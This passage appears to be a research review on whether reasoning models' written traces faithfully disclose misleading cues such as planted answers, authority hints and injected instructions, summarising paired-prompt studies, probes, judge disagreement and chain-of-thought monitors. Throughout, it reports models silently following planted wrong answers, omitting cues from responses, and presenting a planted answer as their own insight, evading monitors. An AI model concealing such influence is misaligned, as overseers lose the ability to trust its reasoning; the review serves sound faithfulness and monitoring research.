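# Whether a Model's Stated Recognition of Misleading Input Reflects Its Internal Processing

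## What does it mean for a statement about misleading input to be faithful?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning concerns the input. A model may write that a hint looks planted, that a claim in a document is false, or that a web page contains an instruction meant to hijack it. It may also follow any of these without mentioning it. Researchers study whether these statements and omissions match what happens inside the model, partly because people have begun to rely on the written reasoning. OpenAI's August 2026 containment plan for its next frontier model relies on monitors that read the model's reasoning and interrupt high-risk activity, as Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) note in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*.

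### One question, with and without a cue

An experimenter might ask a model to diagnose a 70-year-old man with a hot, swollen big toe and needle-shaped crystals in the joint fluid. The options are (A) rheumatoid arthritis, (B) gout, (C) an infected joint and (D) pseudogout. Needle-shaped crystals point to gout, and the model answers B. The experimenter then adds "The correct answer is D" after the options and asks again, and the model answers D.

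The patient is invented, but the design comes from Linzmayer and Elhadad, who put 8,627 medical questions to three models with and without such a sentence. The added sentence is a cue, which is content that an experimenter adds to the input to push the model towards a particular answer. A cue may be a bare assertion, as here, or fabricated evidence for the wrong option. Uptake is how often the model gives the answer a cue points to, compared with how often it gives that answer without the cue. A small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, chose the targeted wrong option 12% of the time without a cue and 73% after a bare assertion.

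A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. The response is the answer text the user sees afterwards. For the man with the swollen toe, the trace that leads to D could take several forms. In a silent trace, the model never mentions the cue. It writes that crystals in an older patient's joint suggest pseudogout, and picks D. In a repeating trace, the model repeats the cue as information, writing, "We are told the answer is D, and pseudogout does produce crystals." In a doubting trace, the model objects, "The line naming D looks wrong, since these crystals suggest gout", but still picks D. Disclosure is any mention of the cue, so the repeating and doubting traces both count. Only the doubting trace contains a stated recognition, which is a statement that the input is misleading.

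*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports something close to a model doubting a cue and following it anyway. Asked where in the body tonsillar tissue is commonly found, Qwen3-32B chose the correct option, C. After the user wrote "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again and concluded in its trace that the answer was C, but gave D in its response. On 700 general-knowledge questions with eight rounds of such pushback, the trace still reached the correct option in about half of the cases where the response first turned wrong. These cases are similar to a trace that doubts the cue, but not the same, because the pressure came from a user's objections and the traces kept the right answer without necessarily calling the user misleading.

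### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at each layer and token are its activations. Most of the work on misleading input looks at the residual stream, the running vector that the layers read and add to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, describe one layer's update roughly as follows:

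new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each token. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector at a late layer is the sum of the original input representation and the outputs of all earlier layers.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe, which computes a score z = w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, w holds one learned weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. To build a probe for the medical cue, a researcher would run the model on many questions with a cue and many without, record h each time, and fit w and b so that the cued questions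 score higher.

Researchers usually grade such a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two cued questions the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean questions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three clean scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the cued question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The same measure works for a detector that reads text. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in use, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds and a working monitor has to pick one. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a second model read the traces of gpt-oss-120b for signs of outside influence. It reached an AUROC of 0.89, but at a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of clean cases, it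 caught only 46% of the steered ones.

Steering changes a model's activations instead of only reading them. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several values at once, gives the standard form h ← h + αv. At a chosen layer, the researcher adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the residual stream, and the later layers process the altered state. The vector is often a difference of averages, such as the mean activation on compliant responses minus the mean on non-compliant ones. If adding or removing v changes what the model does, the altered state has a causal effect on behaviour, which a probe's score alone cannot establish. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the size and kind of the effect vary with context, because the later layers process the same vector differently in different states.

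### Encoding, recognition, influence and mention

With these tools we can separate four questions about the sentence "The correct answer is D": whether the model encodes its content, whether the model recognises it as misleading, whether it influences the answer, and whether the model mentions it. Much confusion in this field comes from treating evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

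A misleading sentence is part of the input, so we should expect the model's activations to contain some trace of it. Finding that trace tells us little about whether the model's statement about the sentence is faithful. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to predict which option a hint had pointed to, using activations from the end of reasoning traces that never mentioned the hint. For two of their three models, the probes were correct more than 86% of the time, even when the model had not followed the hint.

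Recognizing misleading input requires a model to represent an assertion as unreliable, not just to encode "someone asserts D". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a probe has found a representation of some property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them, and it must be possible for them to misrepresent it. In the swollen toe example, internal recognition would be a state that tends to occur when the input is misleading, affects what the model does next, and could also occur by mistake when the added sentence is honest. A state that only tracks the presence of an extra sentence fails this standard. This is a practical concern, since *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that simple statistics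 of the conversation, mostly position, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in one standard evaluation of probes for injected instructions.

A hint influences a model's answer if the model would have answered differently without it. Mirtaheri and Belkin test this by running each question with and without a hint. A model that switches to the hinted option is "motivated", one that keeps its different original answer is "resistant", and one that would have chosen the hinted option anyway is "aligned". In aligned cases, the answer agrees with the hint, but this isn't evidence that the hint had any effect. A single pair of runs can also mislead, since models sample their text with some randomness. Linzmayer and Elhadad checked this on 444 questions that the small DeepSeek model had answered correctly at first. In fresh runs without a cue, the model chose the targeted wrong option 5% of the time, compared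 with 86% with the bare assertion. The cue's effect is much larger than the noise over the whole set, but without repeated runs, some doubt remains about whether the cue caused a particular switch of answer for one patient.

Mention looks like the simplest of the four, but identifying it still requires rules. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a judge model label each sentence. When the cue is a bare assertion, their rules count "we are told the answer is D" as a mention, but not a sentence that merely concludes "the answer is D". They also distinguish acknowledging a cue from "laundering" it, which means restating its content as the model's own knowledge. Duzan and Cooper Stickland, in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), give their judge the labels "influenced", "noticed" and "none", and "noticed" covers both registering the cue without using it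 and dismissing it. Neither scheme has a separate label for statements that the cue is misleading. Disclosure figures therefore do not measure stated recognition, though readers may easily assume they do. Young, in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), checks the trace and the answer text separately, because a model can mention a hint in one and omit it from the other.

The table lists the combinations that matter most. It leaves out encoding, which is present in every row.

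| Case | Internal recognition | Influence on the answer | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition stated, cue resisted | yes | no | calls the cue misleading |
| Recognition stated, cue followed | yes | yes | calls the cue misleading |
| Recognition stated without an internal counterpart | no | yes or no | calls the cue misleading |
| Internal recognition left unstated | yes | yes or no | nothing about the cue, or a neutral mention |
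| Silent uptake | no | yes | nothing about the cue |
| Open reliance | no | yes | gives the cue as a reason |
| Idle mention | no | no | mentions the cue, which changed nothing |

Models often acknowledge a hint without following it. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they acknowledged hints attributed to an expert 56.4% of the time but followed them 14.5% of the time.

Rows that produce the same text are harder to tell apart. The doubting trace about the swollen toe fits equally well a model that recognised the cue and gave way to it and a model that wrote a sentence of doubt without recognising the cue. The silent trace fits both a model that followed the cue without recognising it and one that recognised it without saying so. There is some reason to take each possibility seriously. Dong and colleagues could predict from activations whether an agent had just read an injected instruction,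 in models that often failed to write about the risk or to act safely on it, although predicting exposure does not show recognition. Conversely, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that on easy questions two large reasoning models kept writing as if they were deliberating well after a probe could read their final answer from the activations.

Despite that finding, some of what a model writes about its own reasoning may still be informative. Boppana and colleagues also found that models backtracked or reported a sudden realisation almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large internal shift. Their results were inconsistent on whether the written change and the internal shift occurred at the same point in the response. Neither finding concerns misleading cues, but together they make it plausible that a statement of doubt can carry information about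 the response as a whole while being a poor guide to what was happening in the model when it wrote the statement.

### False accounts and incomplete ones

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and argue that an explanation can have either without the other. As an example, they imagine a system that explains its output by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights never reflected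 how the system worked.

On their view, human judgement of an explanation's quality therefore cannot measure its faithfulness. In the doubting trace, "The line naming D looks wrong, since these crystals suggest gout" is medically correct, including the reason it gives, but it may still misdescribe the model. The model might have produced the sentence because such objections often follow such assertions in its training text, with no internal state representing the cue as misleading and no effect on the choice of D. Knowing about gout lets a reader check the medical claim but not the claim about the model.

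Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model and task or a given region of inputs, rather than as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information, and a critic can always find some input where the two diverge. For stated recognition, a rate for a specific model and kind of cue would therefore be much more useful than a general verdict on whether models actually notice misleading input.

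A common test counts a trace as unfaithful whenever a hint changed the answer and the trace doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. A model's computation runs in parallel across many components, so a trace that renders it as a sequence of sentences has to leave some of it out. They point out that a trace may omit the hint even when it is detailed enough for an outsider to predict the answer from it. The test can also wrongly pass a trace that mentions the hint when the hint did not drive the decision.

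In the silent trace, the model cites the patient's age in favour of pseudogout, and this account could be either incomplete or false. If the cue led the model to give more weight to age and less to the shape of the crystals, the account is incomplete, because age did affect the answer and the trace omits only why it counted for so much. If the model had settled on D before it wrote anything and age did not affect the answer, the account is false, because it presents age as a reason when it was not one. The wording is identical in both cases, and it is disputed which case is typical of silent traces.

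The distinction seems right, but it is little help to someone who reads a trace to learn whether anything outside the case influenced the answer, because the missing sentence was the one that mattered to them. As a defence, it also applies more readily to omissions than to stated recognitions. A model that says it recognizes misleading input is claiming to have registered the input as misleading. If it has no such internal state, the statement is false and can't be defended as merely incomplete.

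### What text, paired runs and activations can each establish

No single measurement covers the whole table. Reading the text shows whether the model mentioned the cue and whether it called the cue misleading. Running the same question without the cue, preferably many times, shows whether the cue influenced the answer. Neither method can establish whether the model internally recognised the cue as misleading, because models with the same inputs and outputs can differ in how they compute those outputs, a point Barez and colleagues make about behavioural evaluation in general. A model could answer D and write a sentence of doubt with or without that recognition, so only work on its activations can provide evidence about it.

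Probing gives imperfect evidence of whether a statement is faithful. A successful probe shows that information is available in the activations, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that the model may not use it. More powerful probes make this problem worse. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) relays the warning that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses. Steering can supply causal evidence, but it requires finding the right direction first, and Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which changes behaviour may be only one of several ways the model represents a concept.

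For the man with the swollen toe, a better experiment would vary whether the added sentence is true while keeping its wording fixed. Linzmayer and Elhadad already include a condition in which the same bare assertion names the correct option. A researcher could train a probe to distinguish the false assertions from the true ones across many questions, with the answer letters balanced. Every prompt would contain an added sentence, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting one. It might still succeed by detecting that the model favours another answer, which would show that the model disagrees with the cue but not that it represents the cue as misleading. The researcher would then remove the direction the probe had found and check whether the written doubts disappear while the model's medical knowledge survives. If so, the doubts would at least depend on something inside the model that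 tracks whether the cue is false.

Outsiders often lack the access that experiments of this kind require. Linzmayer and Elhadad could measure only uptake and the mentions in responses for their study's third model, GPT-5.4, because OpenAI releases neither its weights nor its full traces.

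## How often do models mention a misleading cue that changed their answer?

Most evidence on whether models mention these cues comes from one experimental design, which needs only the model's text and so works on models whose weights are secret. Researchers ask a question with and without a cue, keep the cases where the answer switched to the option the cue suggested, and check whether the model mentioned the cue. Published rates of mention range from near zero to almost 99%, partly because models and cues differ a great deal and partly because researchers select and score cases differently.

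### The paired-prompt test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For each model, question and type of cue, the procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question without the cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, picked at random.
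3. Keep the case only if the second answer differs from the first and matches the cued option.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the text acknowledges the cue.

Researchers often call the cue a hint and the result a faithfulness rate. It is really a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = switched cases in which the text mentions the cue ÷ all switched cases

The third step excludes answers that already agreed with the cue, but not switches that happened by chance. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that randomness and small prompt changes made models switch answers about 1% to 5% of the time, while the cues in their study made reasoning models switch about 10% to 30% of the time. With a weak cue, chance switches could therefore make up a sizeable share of the cases, and in those cases the model has no influence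 from the cue to disclose.

An invented example shows how much the counting matters. A researcher puts 200 medical questions to a model, each with an added sentence naming a wrong option, as with the swollen toe. The answer moves to that option in 100 of them. The researcher then sorts all 200 traces:

| What the trace does | Answer moved to the cued option | Answer did not move | All |
|---|---|---|---|
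| Calls the cue misleading | 15 | 70 | 85 |
| Mentions the cue without calling it misleading | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Never mentions the cue | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The formula gives 60 out of 100, or 60%. Counting all 200 traces gives 75%, because this model nearly always mentions a cue it rejects. If repeated runs without the cue suggest that 10 of the 100 switches would have happened anyway, and none of those 10 traces mentions the cue, excluding them gives 60 out of 90, or 67%. A researcher might also keep only the questions the model answered correctly at first. If that leaves 80 switches and 52 of those traces mention the cue, the rate is 65%.

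Stated recognition is much rarer in this example. Only 15 of the 100 traces that ended in the cued answer called the cue misleading, so treating the 60% as the recognition rate would overestimate it fourfold. A single silent trace here has an 80% chance of belonging to a switched answer, since 40 of the 50 silent traces do.

Published studies make all of these choices. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, counts only cases in which a correct answer changed to the cued wrong one, and uses open-ended questions so that the model is unlikely to guess the cued answer. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, subtract the rate at which each model picks the cued option when there is no cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad label every run, whether or not the answer changed. None of the headline rates separates traces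 in which the model calls the cue misleading from traces in which it only mentions the cue.

### From Turpin to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 by adding biasing features to reasoning problems, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. According to Young, these features shifted models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Models at the time could write out steps when prompted, but their developers had not trained them to reason at length.

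Chua and Evans tested whether reasoning models mention such cues more often. One of their cues was a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When this cue changed the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks R1's reasoning training. Their judge counted a response only if it conveyed that the cue had changed the model's choice, so repeating the cue's text was not enough.

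Even under this rule, a model can disclose a cue's influence without expressing any suspicion of the cue. In one of their examples, the reasoning model QwQ judged that the Mississippian culture best fitted a question about temple mounds, noted that the professor had chosen the Hohokam, and deferred to the professor. QwQ openly describes the cue's effect in its trace, but it treats the disagreement as a sign that it may have missed something and never suggests that the professor is wrong.

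Disclosure also depended heavily on the cue. In another condition, Chua and Evans put a black square next to the right option in easy worked examples, then next to a possibly wrong option in the real question. R1 disclosed this cue 25% of the time. When the user objected to a first answer and asked "Are you sure?", disclosure was near zero for every model. That last result may be less worrying, since the user can see their own objection above the new answer.

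Chua and Evans suggest that older models disclose less because of reward models, which score outputs during training. Developers of the older models commonly scored the whole output, including the written reasoning, whereas R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers. A reward model that has no information that the answer changed may treat a mention of a professor's influence as confusion. Without access to the real reward models, the researchers had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, and the ones that left out the cue scored higher. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that training models to give pleasing explanations can unintentionally reduce disclosure.

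A few months later, Chen and colleagues reported lower figures. In Anthropic's summary of their work, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time on average, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For more troubling cues, such as a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, which suggests the models weren't omitting it just to be brief.

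Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. The models learned to follow the cue in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that all these tests are contrived. Real tasks rarely come with a planted answer, and the questions may have been too easy for the models to need their written reasoning.

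### Traces mention cues that responses leave out

Young's rates in *Lie to Me* are mostly higher. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, disclosure rates in the 10,276 switched cases averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a looser judging standard and possible updates to the model could each have contributed to the difference.

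The two studies also differ on which cues models tend to disclose. In Young's, models were least likely to disclose a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%) and most likely to disclose an answer taken from a stolen key (79.4%). Young interprets this to mean that models acknowledge social pressure less readily than rule-breaking. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, R1 disclosed the cues about unauthorised access less often than usual. The wording could matter here, since Chen and colleagues let the model decide whether to use the information, while Young's version told it to do so.

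Young also searched traces and responses separately for words associated with each cue, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". About 87.5% of traces contained such a word, against 28.6% of responses. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. The follow-up paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say* sorted 10,506 cases by where the words appeared:

| Where cue-related words appear | Share of cases |
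|---|---|
| Trace and response | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Response only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The direction of this gap is convincing, but its size is less certain. The paper describes keyword matching as conservative because it misses paraphrases. Keyword matching can also overcount, because the search terms include "consistent", "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which often appear in reasoning unrelated to a cue. Such words are more likely to appear by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens than in a short response.

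Young suggests that models internally recognise a cue's influence and systematically suppress mention of it in their responses. These data can't establish internal recognition, because the trace is also just text the model produced. Suppression is also hard to infer from an omission, since a short response leaves out most of what was in the trace. A better test would compare how often models omit the cue with how often they omit harmless considerations that had equal weight in the trace.

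### How much depends on the judge

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 switched cases in three ways. Matching the traces against 38 text patterns showed disclosure in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three judge models for the traces that matched no pattern raised the rate to 82.6%. The 69.7% above came from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each trace relied on the cue as a reason for its answer.

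For the professor cue, the patterns plus the panel gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. Young measures agreement between the two with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two methods agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each finds disclosure. They agreed on 56.5% of the professor cases and would have agreed on about 53.7% by chance, so κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06, barely above chance. For cues about an automated grader, κ was 0.42.

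In 883 of the 2,034 professor cases, only the patterns and panel found disclosure, and in two cases only Sonnet did. In a trace, the model might note that the professor favours D, work through the question, and settle on D with a medical argument. The text patterns count this as disclosure, whereas Sonnet may decide that the medical argument led to the answer. The higher figure, from the patterns and panel, is the better measure of whether the model mentioned the cue. Sonnet's figure comes closer to measuring whether the trace explains the switch, but Sonnet was also judging from text, which may not show what the answer depended on.

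These choices also affect how models rank against each other. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first out of 12 under the patterns and panel but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Young writes in *Lie to Me* that relative rankings stay stable across the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with these reversals in the same data. The panel also didn't see all of the longer traces, because Young cut each one to 4,000 characters, and some models' typical traces ran to more than 3,000 tokens, or well over 10,000 characters. Results also vary with the judge model, as Claude 3 Opus finds less disclosure in R1's traces than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 does.

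### Do newer models still follow hints?

In September 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system card (the document describing a model's safety tests) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it no longer had a viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning, because its best earlier tests relied on misbehaviour it no longer regularly saw in recent models. This overstated the change, since recent Claude models still follow incorrect hints, though generally less than the models Chen and colleagues tested. Sonnet 4.5 is most susceptible to a piece of code that seems to leak the grader's answer.

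Recent models follow correct hints more often than incorrect ones, and mention them less often. But results from correct hints are harder to interpret. A model that gets a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt without using the hint, and the test would then wrongly count it as having used the hint without mentioning it. Tests with misleading hints largely avoid this problem, because a model is less likely to choose one particular wrong option on its own.

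Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly, and planted a wrong answer in a metadata tag. All 11 chose the planted answer more often with the tag than without it. The researchers measured silent influence as the share of questions on which a model followed the cue without mentioning it, minus the share on which it chose the same answer with no cue. Silent influence was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5.

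How often a model followed a cue didn't predict how often it disclosed the cue. Gemini 3 Flash followed the planted answer most often but was in the middle of the group for disclosure, while GPT-5.5 followed it only moderately often and disclosed least. A single combined score would hide this difference. GPT-5.5's disclosure rate is harder to interpret because OpenAI withholds its models' full traces. If a summary leaves out a passing reference to the metadata, the result looks the same as if the trace had never mentioned it.

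Dhoot and colleagues also tried cues that the model had to decode, such as by evaluating an arithmetic expression. With these cues, the rate at which most models followed the cue without mentioning it fell to near the level expected without a cue. The models may have been unable to decode the cue without writing out the steps, or they may have been less likely to use it once they had reasoned about it in writing. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

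They then repeated the simple test on versions of one model, OLMo-3, saved at successive stages of training. The version produced by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, followed cues the most and concealed them the least. In its traces, it often derived the correct answer, noted the conflict with the planted one, and wrote that it was giving in, much like the doubting trace about the swollen toe. After the next stage, which trained the model on preferred and rejected responses, it followed cues less often. When it did follow one, it tended to rework its argument until it reached the planted answer and to present the result as its own insight. A final stage of reinforcement learning further reduced how often the model followed cues but did not bring the disclosures back.

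A model can therefore be misled less often, but its remaining failures can be harder to detect. This evidence comes from only one family of models, and the description of the traces is based on manual reading rather than a count. Still, it suggests that whether a model admits a conflict in writing depends on its training as well as on whatever it detects about the cue.

### Bare assertions and fabricated evidence in medicine

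The most detailed recent study, by Linzmayer and Elhadad (September 2026), compared a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct with a fabricated clinical claim supporting the same option. For one question about the liver, the assertion was "The correct answer is D," and the claim was a false statement about which duct system drains a particular segment. The false claims came from MedMisBench, a set of clinician-reviewed medical questions.

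Each of the 8,627 questions appeared in five versions: without a cue, with a false claim, with a false assertion, and with a true version of each. Each of three models answered every version once, giving 129,405 answers. The table gives the results for the false cues. The uptake column covers all the questions, and the last two columns cover the 1,153 for which the researchers scored disclosure.

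| Model and false cue | Chose the targeted option, without cue → with cue | Responses that never mention the cue | Silent responses that chose the targeted option |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, assertion | 12% → 73% | 73% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, evidence | 12% → 63% | 10% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, assertion | 8% → 62% | 93% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120b, evidence | 8% → 43% | 54% | 15% |
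| GPT-5.4, assertion | 5% → 49% | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, evidence | 5% → 21% | 52% | 2% |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the fabricated evidence. GPT-5.4 was the most resistant to both but had the widest gap between them, at 27 percentage points. A model with good medical knowledge can check a false claim about the liver, but a bare assertion contains nothing it can check. The model might also treat the assertion as a leaked answer key, which would usually be worth following. True cues raised every model's accuracy above 88%.

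The cue's effect depended heavily on the source it named. GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the targeted option rose by 71 points when the assertion cited an authority such as a clinical guideline, by 53 points when it cited no source, and by only 4 points when it cited a patient. The model evidently discounts some assertions, but this could reflect a general habit of giving patients' opinions little weight, so it doesn't show that the model recognised a particular sentence as misleading.

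Linzmayer and Elhadad used cues with no stated source and had GPT-4.1 judge separately whether each trace and each response mentioned the cue. Only the DeepSeek model and gpt-oss-120b expose their traces, and those traces mentioned the cue in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and cue. An annotator who labelled 100 of the texts without seeing GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with it on 97 (κ = 0.94). In the other three, which all involved fabricated evidence, GPT-4.1 found a mention and the annotator did not. The annotator had no clinical training, but the task was to spot mentions, not to assess the medicine.

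Models mentioned the assertion less often than the evidence, but the scoring rules probably account for some of that difference. Restating a fabricated claim counts as a mention, while concluding "the answer is D" does not. A model almost has to repeat the fabricated evidence to argue from it for the wrong option, so many of these mentions may be repetition, with no sign that the model detected a problem.

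This also helps explain the last column of the table. Responses that didn't mention the evidence had usually not used it, but most of those that didn't mention a bare assertion had chosen the targeted option. A clinician who reads a response with no mention of outside influence can't tell whether the omission is a good sign without already knowing what kind of misleading content the model saw.

These figures include answers that resisted the cue. Among answers that took the targeted option, with both kinds of cue combined, the trace did not mention the cue in 208 of 1,779 cases (12%) for the DeepSeek model and 29 of 1,401 (2%) for gpt-oss-120b. The responses did not mention it in 42% and 62% of the same cases, respectively, and GPT-5.4's responses did not mention it in 64% of its cases. These results confirm Young's finding that traces mention the cue more often than responses do. They use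 a much better measure than keywords, but cover only two models.

### Can a monitor catch what the model doesn't mention?

A monitor might detect a cue's influence even without an explicit mention, by spotting an oddly weak argument or an unsupported conclusion. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this by giving a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, the original question without the cue, along with either the trace or the response. The model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. As before, the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of answers to uncued questions.

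With general instructions, the monitor caught 46% of the steered answers from gpt-oss-120b's traces, but only 9% to 18% from any model's responses. For the DeepSeek model, it caught 18% from both traces and responses. A second prompt described signs of steering, such as an answer that appears late without support from the preceding reasoning. With this prompt, the monitor caught 78% from gpt-oss-120b's traces and 41% from the DeepSeek model's, but at most 32% from any model's responses. The researchers wrote this guidance after studying the same data they tested it on, so the improvement could be smaller on new cases.

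The monitor could barely tell correct from incorrect answers to the uncued questions (AUROC 0.51 to 0.61), so it was not simply detecting wrong answers. But it received the question without the cue, which would make it easier to spot fabricated findings in the trace. A monitor in a hospital might lack this advantage, since it might receive the same contaminated record as the model. The test cases were also simpler than real medical records, with a single misleading sentence in a fixed place.

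In every condition, the monitor had more trouble detecting silent cases, where the trace didn't mention the cue. With general instructions, its AUROC on the DeepSeek model's traces was 0.78 when the trace mentioned the cue and 0.59, not far above chance, when it didn't. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 0.89 and 0.67, though the 0.67 is based on only 29 silent traces. The guided prompt did not eliminate the gap. A separate experiment, in which Linzmayer and Elhadad transplanted silent traces onto uncued questions, suggests that the silent text may still carry some influence that the monitor misses. Probes can also sometimes recover an unmentioned hint from the activations.

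## Does the written reasoning carry the cue's influence?

The silent trace about the swollen toe contains reasons for diagnosing pseudogout but doesn't mention the cue. Those reasons may have helped produce the answer, or the model may have selected D before writing them. Researchers try to tell which happened by deleting the text, editing it or moving it to another prompt, and checking whether the answer changes.

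### Silent traces under other tests

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a reasoning trace that does not mention a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and they tested such traces with other measures of faithfulness. They gave three small models questions with one of three cues: a professor's opinion, an answer in a metadata tag, or black squares beside the suggested option. In every setting, when the cue changed the answer, roughly 80% or more of the traces did not mention it. They repeated part of the experiments on two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B.

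One measure, Filler Tokens, replaces the whole trace with "..." and asks for the answer again, with the cue still in the prompt. If the answer changes, the cue alone was not enough to produce the original answer, and the text contributed. The table shows how often the answer changed for selected models and question sets.

| Model and question set | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
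| Gemma-3-4B, ARC-Easy | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 427 of 2,272 (19%) | 34 of 69 (49%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Easy | 61 of 158 (39%) | 76 of 160 (48%) | 58 of 95 (61%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, OpenbookQA | 15 of 120 (13%) | 1 of 471 (0.2%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Qwen-3-32B, OpenbookQA | 31 of 55 (56%) | 36 of 146 (25%) | 47 of 65 (72%) |
| Qwen-3-32B, StrategyQA | 13 of 110 (12%) | 0 of 160 (0%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

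For the two larger models, the effect of deleting the reasoning trace depended heavily on the type of cue. A metadata tag states the answer outright, so a model can copy it without reasoning, and deleting the trace rarely changed the answer. Black squares are less direct, and Qwen often needed its trace to reach the option they marked. Even when deleting the trace didn't change the answer, the trace may still have contributed to it, because the cue and the trace may each be enough to produce the same answer.

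The other measure, FUR (faithfulness through unlearning reasoning steps), changes the model instead of the text. The researchers retrain the model to "unlearn" one step of the trace, then ask it the cued question without any trace. If the answer changes, the step counts as faithful, and a trace passes if it has at least one such step. With the professor cue on ARC-Easy, 54 of 83 usable traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed, compared with 239 of 711 from Gemma-3-4B. This standard is generous because a long trace has many chances to pass. The test also works only where the model gives the same answer with and without its trace, which are the cases where the answer depended least on the trace.

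Both measures test whether the text, or the knowledge in it, matters to the answer, but not whether the trace accurately explains why the model gave that answer. The comparison still supports Zaman and Srivastava's limited conclusion that a missing mention does not by itself prove unfaithfulness. They do not claim that all traces are faithful.

### Would the model mention the cue if it tried again?

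If a silent trace is merely incomplete, another attempt at the same question might include the missing mention. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces per question and kept those that ended in the cued answer. They then estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the cue:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

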